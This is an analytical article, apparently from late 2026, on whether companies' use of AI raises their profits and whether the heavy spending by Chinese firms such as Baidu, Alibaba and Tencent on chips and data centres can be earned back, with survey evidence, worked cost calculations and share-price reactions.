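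Even that judgement can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Afterwards the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

The trial was small, and it tested the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than the agents of late 2026. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, some programmers refused to give up AI for tasks where they expected it to help, which made the comparison unreliable. The original result is a poor guide to the effect of current tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust the 80 percent figure, because people who misjudged the effect of an older tool could misjudge a newer one too.

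PwC's survey is also dated. Executives who answered in September 2025 were describing a period that began in September 2024, so part of the evidence was more than two years old when 高 quoted it in November 2026. Models had improved enormously in between. McKinsey's results partly counter this objection, because its respondents had much better models in the spring of 2026 and were no more likely to report a profit than a year earlier.

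The surveys also provide little information about small companies. In the Deloitte and HKU survey, about four in five respondents worked for companies with more than 1,000 employees. 高 reports that Saravoot Yoovidhya, who runs the Thai drinks company TCP Group, told the summit that many smaller companies in Southeast Asia lack the money and access to technology to digitise on their own.

Finally, all three consulting firms sell advice on how to adopt AI, and all three recommend changing the organisation. Their evidence that this helps is suggestive. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the organisations with large gains had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money, and the group with large gains had only 92 respondents. A fairer test would be to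 redesign work in randomly chosen departments and leave the rest alone.

### What AI saves when somebody measures it

Measurements inside companies avoid some of these problems. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer service agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. They compared agents who had the assistant with those who didn't yet, and found that it raised problems solved per hour by about 15 percent. New and less skilled agents gained the most, and the best agents gained very little.

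A gain of 15 percent means that the same number of complaints takes about 13 percent less time. If the company spends 100 million yuan a year on these agents, it could save up to 13 million, minus the cost of the AI. But it saves the money only if it employs fewer agents or gives them other useful work. If it keeps them all on the same work, customers may get better service, but the wage bill stays the same.

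Software offers larger savings. In 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version had more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer led most of the work, with a team supporting him. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

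GitHub's wage costs aren't public, so this estimate of the saving uses assumed ones. Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year and the old method needed six engineers for 18 months, for a total of $2.25 million. If three people worked full-time on the new version, their wages would be about $220,000. With the AI bill, the new version would cost $340,000, saving GitHub about $1.9 million.

That calculation assumes GitHub would have rewritten the software anyway. Companies usually avoid such rewrites because they are expensive and customers don't pay extra for them. If GitHub would otherwise have kept the old code, AI led it to spend $340,000 rather than save $1.9 million, and the rewrite was worthwhile only if the new software is cheaper to run or easier to improve. A company can therefore become much more productive at a task without earning more, at least at first, because it does more of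 that task.

GitHub also sells AI coding tools, so it stands to gain from the story. Still, the size of the rewrite and the time it took are much firmer evidence than anything in the surveys.

### Where the savings go

Competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers, as with the two invented parcel companies, but much of the benefit is lost before it can lower prices.

Some savings from AI are real but so small that a slight rise in another cost, such as steel, would hide them. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about 41 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, usually by 10 percent or less. If a manufacturer with total costs of 1 billion yuan spends 50 million on planning its supplies, and AI cuts that by 5 percent, it saves 2.5 million yuan, or 0.25 percent of its total costs.

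Employees keep other savings as spare time. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. This helps explain why 80 percent of people felt more productive while only 37 percent saw any effect on profit.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found a similar gap in Denmark. The study combined surveys of 25,000 workers with official records of their pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour a week, but the study found no clear effect on their pay or hours. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, so they describe people asking a chatbot for help rather than handing whole tasks to an agent.

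Speeding up one stage of work can also create a backlog at the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Yet 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while only 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing.

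The same thing can happen in a business. A cosmetics company's chemists might design ten creams a month, all of which its laboratory can test. If AI lets the chemists design 40, the laboratory can still test only ten, so the company launches no more products than before and has to pay for the AI. It gains only if the ten most promising of the 40 designs are better than the ten it used to have. To gain more, it has to expand the laboratory, which costs money and may take years.

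Checking the AI's work is often the new bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI's progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent.

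AI work that is 82 percent good enough can save much less than 82 percent of the labour, because someone has to check and repair it. If an analyst needs 20 hours to write a report and 12 hours to check and repair the AI's version, the AI saves eight hours. If its mistakes are so hard to spot that the analyst has to trace every figure to its source, it may save nothing. Epoch AI's tasks are unusually demanding, though, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Plenty of ordinary office work is held to a lower standard and is easier to check.

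### Slow organisations and rising bills

Executives in Deloitte and HKU's survey blamed their own organisations more than the technology. Fifty percent named organisation and culture as a barrier, 47 percent named how they had carried out their projects, and 39 percent named technology. The most common specific complaint was that departments didn't work together. This supports Li's claim that companies lag behind the models. But the third most common complaint was the quality or availability of data, which a company can't fix by reorganising.

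John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University near Shanghai, told 高 that putting AI into existing routines brings small gains in efficiency, while a large jump in productivity requires a new way of running the company. In large traditional companies, that often means cutting whole parts of the business. He said most organisations don't want that pain and aren't yet in enough danger to accept it. He expects technology to keep changing faster than companies do for some time.

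If Quelch is right, profits won't rise steadily as models improve, and may stay flat until a new competitor built around AI takes enough business to frighten the older companies. The older companies' profits could then fall even as AI's value becomes obvious. Dai Wenyuan's condition that AI must become part of a core process is hard to meet for the same reason, since core processes are the ones managers are most afraid to break.

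Companies' AI bills are growing. Michael Chui of McKinsey notes in the same report that the price per token has fallen, but companies' token use has grown even faster. One in five respondents said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of running costs.

Companies also use AI to replace software they would otherwise buy from other companies. Nearly a third of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents. If a company cancels a subscription that costs 1 million yuan and spends 400,000 on building and maintaining a replacement, it saves 600,000 and would report a benefit from AI. The software company also uses AI, but it loses 1 million in sales and would not report a benefit.

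The companies with the largest gains were about three times as likely as the others to have limited their use of coding agents because of cost. The parcel company cancelled allowances nobody needed, but these customers have found a use that works and would presumably buy more tokens if sellers could afford to lower the price.

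## Are Chinese AI companies spending more than they can earn back?

How far sellers can cut prices depends on what they have spent on chips and data centres. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent published their results for July to September 2026 between 16 and 19 November. All three had negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending and similar payments exceeded the cash their businesses brought in.

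| July to September 2026, billions of yuan | Baidu | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 30.8 | 271.5 | 207.3 |
| Cloud revenue | 8.2 | 61.0 | Not published |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 94% | 53% | 35% |
| Net profit for shareholders | 1.4 | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| Capital expenditure | 7.3 | 50.5 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | −4.7 | −34.5 | −69.1 |

Baidu's figures come from 凤凰网, and those in the cloud rows cover only its AI cloud infrastructure. Alibaba's come from 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Tencent's come from its results announcement (2026) and 李 (2026), *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*.

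### Baidu's results on the eve of the summit

Baidu reported earnings on the evening of 16 November, hours before Robin Li gave his warning. Its net profit of 1.395 billion yuan was below the 1.65 billion analysts expected, according to Dow Jones' *Baidu Profit Misses as It Searches for New Growth Driver* (2026).

Baidu's advertising revenue fell by 22 percent, and growth in cloud revenue roughly made up for the loss. But the cloud business is less profitable, because Baidu has to buy more chips and electricity for each extra unit of computing it sells. Excluding its video service iQiyi, Baidu kept 39.4 yuan of every 100 in revenue after direct costs, down from 47.3 a year earlier.

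Revenue from Baidu's AI applications didn't grow. All the growth in its AI revenue came from selling computing power, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Li thinks applications hold the final value, but Baidu's accounts support his complaint about slow adoption better than his forecast.

Baidu's Hong Kong shares closed 5.8 percent lower on 17 November, at HK$70.90, about 46 percent below their price at the end of 2025. During the day, the company's market value was about HK$190 billion, or roughly 163 billion yuan, less than the 276.6 billion yuan it held in cash and investments. Baidu also has debts, but investors were paying very little for its AI business. Its shares might still fall, but AI optimism has not pushed their price too high.

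### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba's cloud business made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, more than double the figure a year earlier. The division that develops its Qwen models and applications lost 10.5 billion yuan, so together they lost about 1.7 billion. Alibaba's total net profit looks much better, but it was raised by 73.3 billion yuan of interest and investment gains.

Alibaba said its capital spending rose because it was adding computing faster, buying more ordinary processors for agents and paying more for chip components, according to 第一财经's *阿里最新财报* (2026). Higher component prices raise a company's spending without giving it more computing to sell.

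Tencent's capital expenditure was more than six times its level a year earlier, and that figure understates its spending on AI. 智东西 calculates in *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) that Tencent also paid about 86 billion yuan in advance for computing. Without those advance payments, its free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan.

Tencent's new AI products, including the office agent WorkBuddy, reduced its adjusted operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan. That profit fell by 6 percent but would have risen by 8 percent without them. Tencent can afford this spending for years because its games, advertising and payments businesses can fund it. The company expects capital spending to stay near its peak through 2027, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports that Tencent's finances should improve significantly from 2028.

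A company that only develops models has no other business to cover its losses. Zhipu, a Beijing developer that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported in its prospectus that it lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million in the first half of 2025, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Those accounts are old for such a fast-growing company. For a more recent comparison, Alibaba's model and application division lost about 2.4 yuan per yuan of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

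### How much revenue would pay for the chips?

A rough formula gives the extra revenue a company needs to recover one year's spending:

yearly revenue = spending ÷ (years of use × cash margin)

The cash margin is the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, wages and other running costs, but not equipment. Alibaba doesn't publish it for its AI business, so any figure is an assumption.

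Alibaba spent 118.2 billion yuan from April to September 2026, a rate of 236.3 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years and the cash margin is 50 percent, Alibaba needs 236.3 ÷ (5 × 0.5), or 94.5 billion yuan, of extra revenue in each of the five years to break even on one year's purchases. That is more than all its AI-related products bring in now, which is 71.7 billion a year based on third-quarter revenue of 17.9 billion.

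| Cash margin | Yearly revenue needed if the equipment lasts 5 years | If it has to pay for itself in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 157.5 billion yuan | 262.6 billion yuan |
| 50% | 94.5 billion yuan | 157.5 billion yuan |
| 70% | 67.5 billion yuan | 112.5 billion yuan |

The right-hand column matters because Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, expects the company to recover its spending on AI computing within three years.

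Alibaba is growing fast enough to make these large sums plausible. Its AI-related revenue was 12.4 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to 研外之意 in *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本*. That is 5.5 billion more than in the previous quarter, which adds about 22 billion to the yearly rate. Four or five more quarters of the same growth would bring in the 94.5 billion.

By then, Alibaba will have another year's purchases to pay for. If it kept spending 236.3 billion yuan a year on equipment that lasts five years, it would eventually need about 473 billion yuan ($70 billion) in yearly revenue from that equipment. Alibaba aims for more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. On these assumptions, the spending pays off if Alibaba gets reasonably close to its target.

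The result depends heavily on the price of computing. If revenue from the same chips falls 30 percent each year, the five-year total is 2.8 times the first year's revenue. Alibaba would then need about 170 billion yuan of revenue in the first year, instead of 94.5 billion, to recover its money at a 50 percent margin.

The formula doesn't account for buildings lasting longer than chips or for some of the equipment serving Alibaba's own shopping sites, both of which make the spending easier to earn back. It also leaves out interest and any profit for shareholders, which raise the amount Alibaba has to earn.

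Baidu does better by this measure. It spent 7.3 billion yuan in the quarter, or 29.2 billion at a yearly rate, and would need 11.7 billion of extra yearly revenue to earn that back at a 50 percent margin. Its AI cloud revenue for the quarter was about 4 billion higher than a year earlier, a yearly rate of 16 billion. That would be enough at a 50 percent margin but not at 30 percent, when Baidu would need 19.5 billion. We can't do the same calculation for Tencent, which doesn't publish its cloud revenue and uses much of its AI to improve advertising and other products.

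### Why cheaper AI can hurt the companies that sell it

Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Cheaper AI benefits users, but its effect on a chip owner's revenue depends on how much usage grows. Imagine a chip that answers 1,000 questions an hour at 0.13 yuan each, earning 130 yuan. A year later, a more efficient model lets the same chip answer 13,000 questions an hour, but competition has cut the price to 0.01 yuan. The chip still earns 130 yuan an hour if customers ask 13 times as many questions, but only 50 yuan if they ask five times as many.

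If use grows faster than efficiency, the price of an answer can fall while the rent for a chip rises, as happened in 2026. Agents have made this possible because they use so many tokens. If growth in use slows before efficiency gains do, rents will fall.

Tencent earns little per token from WorkBuddy. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said WorkBuddy's revenue in the latest seven days had reached a yearly rate of more than $500 million, 李 reports. That is about $1.4 million a day. Users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, so Tencent earns about 1.4 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek, a developer known for its low prices, charged 2.8 cents per million in late 2025 even for text its model had already read.

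WorkBuddy's average is low partly because agents reread a lot of text, and presumably because many of its 10 million daily users pay nothing. Tencent may persuade more of them to pay later, but for now investors can infer very little about the product's profit from its heavy use. Alibaba has the same difficulty with its Qwen app, and cites the app's rising running costs as one reason for its division's larger loss.

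### China's smaller boom

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. In early 2026 Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta together planned about $500 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spent 139 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in the third quarter, roughly a sixth of the three American companies' planned quarterly average. This comparison leaves out ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and of China's most popular chatbot, Doubao, because it is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts.

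The gap in computing may be larger still. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more electricity for the same work. Comparing two sites can't establish the gap between the countries, though, and Chinese companies also rent computing abroad.

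Spending less doesn't make a bubble less likely if revenue is smaller too. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is more than six times the revenue of Alibaba's AI-related products. The businesses differ too much for an exact comparison, but the revenue gap seems about as large as the spending gap.

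The chip shortage protects Chinese companies from overbuilding for now, because they can't buy enough chips to build more data centres than they can use, but this may not last. Alibaba expects its largest investments in 2027 and the first half of 2028, when its chip subsidiary T-Head should be producing many more chips. Tencent's spending will also be near its peak in 2027. If both companies are right about their chip supplies, a lot of new capacity will reach the Chinese market at about the same time, and the price of computing could fall sharply.

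A bust would probably do less damage in China than in the United States. Tencent's profits can absorb heavy losses, and in August Alibaba raised HK$80 billion for AI by selling new shares. Unlike lenders, shareholders don't have to be repaid, so losses on this money are less likely to spread through the banks. The lower spending therefore limits the damage a Chinese bubble could do, but it less clearly reduces the chance of one.

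### The case that there is no bubble

So far, suppliers have had more trouble finding chips than finding customers. Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled in a year. 第一财经 reports that Alibaba's customers were paying more in advance for cloud services, which they would have little reason to do if computing were easy to find. Margins normally fall in an overbuilt industry, but Alibaba's cloud margin, after equipment depreciation, rose from about 12 percent to 14.5 percent in a single quarter.

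Some of this demand may be weaker than it looks, because the customers behind Alibaba's cloud growth include AI laboratories, which may be spending investors' money. But Alibaba also named carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies, which have other income and are less likely to stop buying if investors lose interest in AI.

Anthropic is the best example of customers paying for AI on a huge scale. Its quarterly revenue grew about 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion. Its operating loss was $567 million, only about 3 percent of revenue, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

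Anthropic's accounts show that its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in one quarter to 47 percent in the next. The company has also promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, which is about 13 years of revenue at its current rate. Anthropic has shown that customers will pay for AI, but its suppliers are relying on it to find many more of them. Chinese companies can't count on the same success, since they charge much less for their models.

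### How Alibaba changed its mind

In March 2025 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he was starting to see some kind of bubble. He worried that people were building data centres without knowing who would use them, and was astonished by the sums under discussion in the United States. A month earlier, Alibaba had announced a plan to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

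By November 2025 Wu was much less worried, telling analysts on a call that he saw little risk of an AI bubble over the next three years because computing would remain in short supply. On the same call, management suggested that 380 billion yuan might be too little, though it found the revenue from this spending hard to quantify, according to MarketBeat (2025).

The two men's views are compatible, because Tsai was talking about data centres without customers and Wu had customers waiting. But Wu's three years end in late 2028, just after Alibaba expects its investment to peak. A shortage that lasts until then would be weak evidence of what the new data centres will earn in 2029.

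In November 2026 Wu said that Alibaba might cut its long-term computing targets and its overall investment. Caixin reports that the cuts could affect its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Wu blamed changes in computing policy around the world and wasn't worried about demand. A new US rule has made it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power abroad. Alibaba lowered its forecast for next year's cloud growth from more than 50 percent to between 30 and 45 percent, according to 智通财经's *招商证券国际：续将阿里巴巴-W(09988)列为中国互联网行业首选股 收入业绩符合预期* (2026).

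Wu kept the target of $100 billion by 2030, which now looks harder to reach. Second-quarter figures from 研外之意 imply that outside customers were paying Alibaba's cloud business about 141 billion yuan ($21 billion) a year. That revenue has to grow by about 47 percent a year on average to reach $100 billion in four years. If it grows more slowly next year, it will have to grow faster afterwards, and Alibaba is relying on its own chips to make the faster growth possible.

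Wu also expects Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but his forecast is specific enough for them to check.

### The fall in AI shares

American technology shares had fallen sharply before the summit. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI and what they would earn from it. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

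Chip stocks fared worse, with the PHLX index of chip shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq stood at 24,187 on 4 December, slightly below its level after the big drop a month earlier.

Hong Kong's technology shares were also falling by October, so investors were already nervous when Robin Li spoke. On 17 November the Hang Seng index lost 245 points, and Baidu and Alibaba each fell by more than 5 percent, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong business news service.

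Baidu's shares had already lost 5.4 percent in New York after its results, before Li gave his warning at the summit. They opened 3 percent lower in Hong Kong the next morning. Around then, investors also learned of the US rule, which aims to stop the remote use of advanced AI chips. None of the market reports mentions the executives' remarks as a reason for the falls. Li may have made some investors more anxious, but with so much other news, it's impossible to tell from the share prices.

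Shares in the Chinese chip makers SMIC and Hua Hong rose on the same day. If investors had lost faith in Chinese AI as a whole, they should have fallen too. Buyers may have expected the new rule to bring Chinese chip makers more orders, although the headlines don't confirm that either.

The Hang Seng fell again on each of the next two days, and Alibaba and Tencent reached one-year lows on 19 November, according to market headlines published with 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*. Alibaba released its results that evening. The next day its Hong Kong shares were up by almost 3 percent at one point, while the city's main index of technology shares was down by more than 3 percent, 东方财富网 reported. Investors had just learned that Alibaba's cloud profit had more than doubled and that the company might spend less on computing than it had planned, and either piece of news could have lifted the shares.
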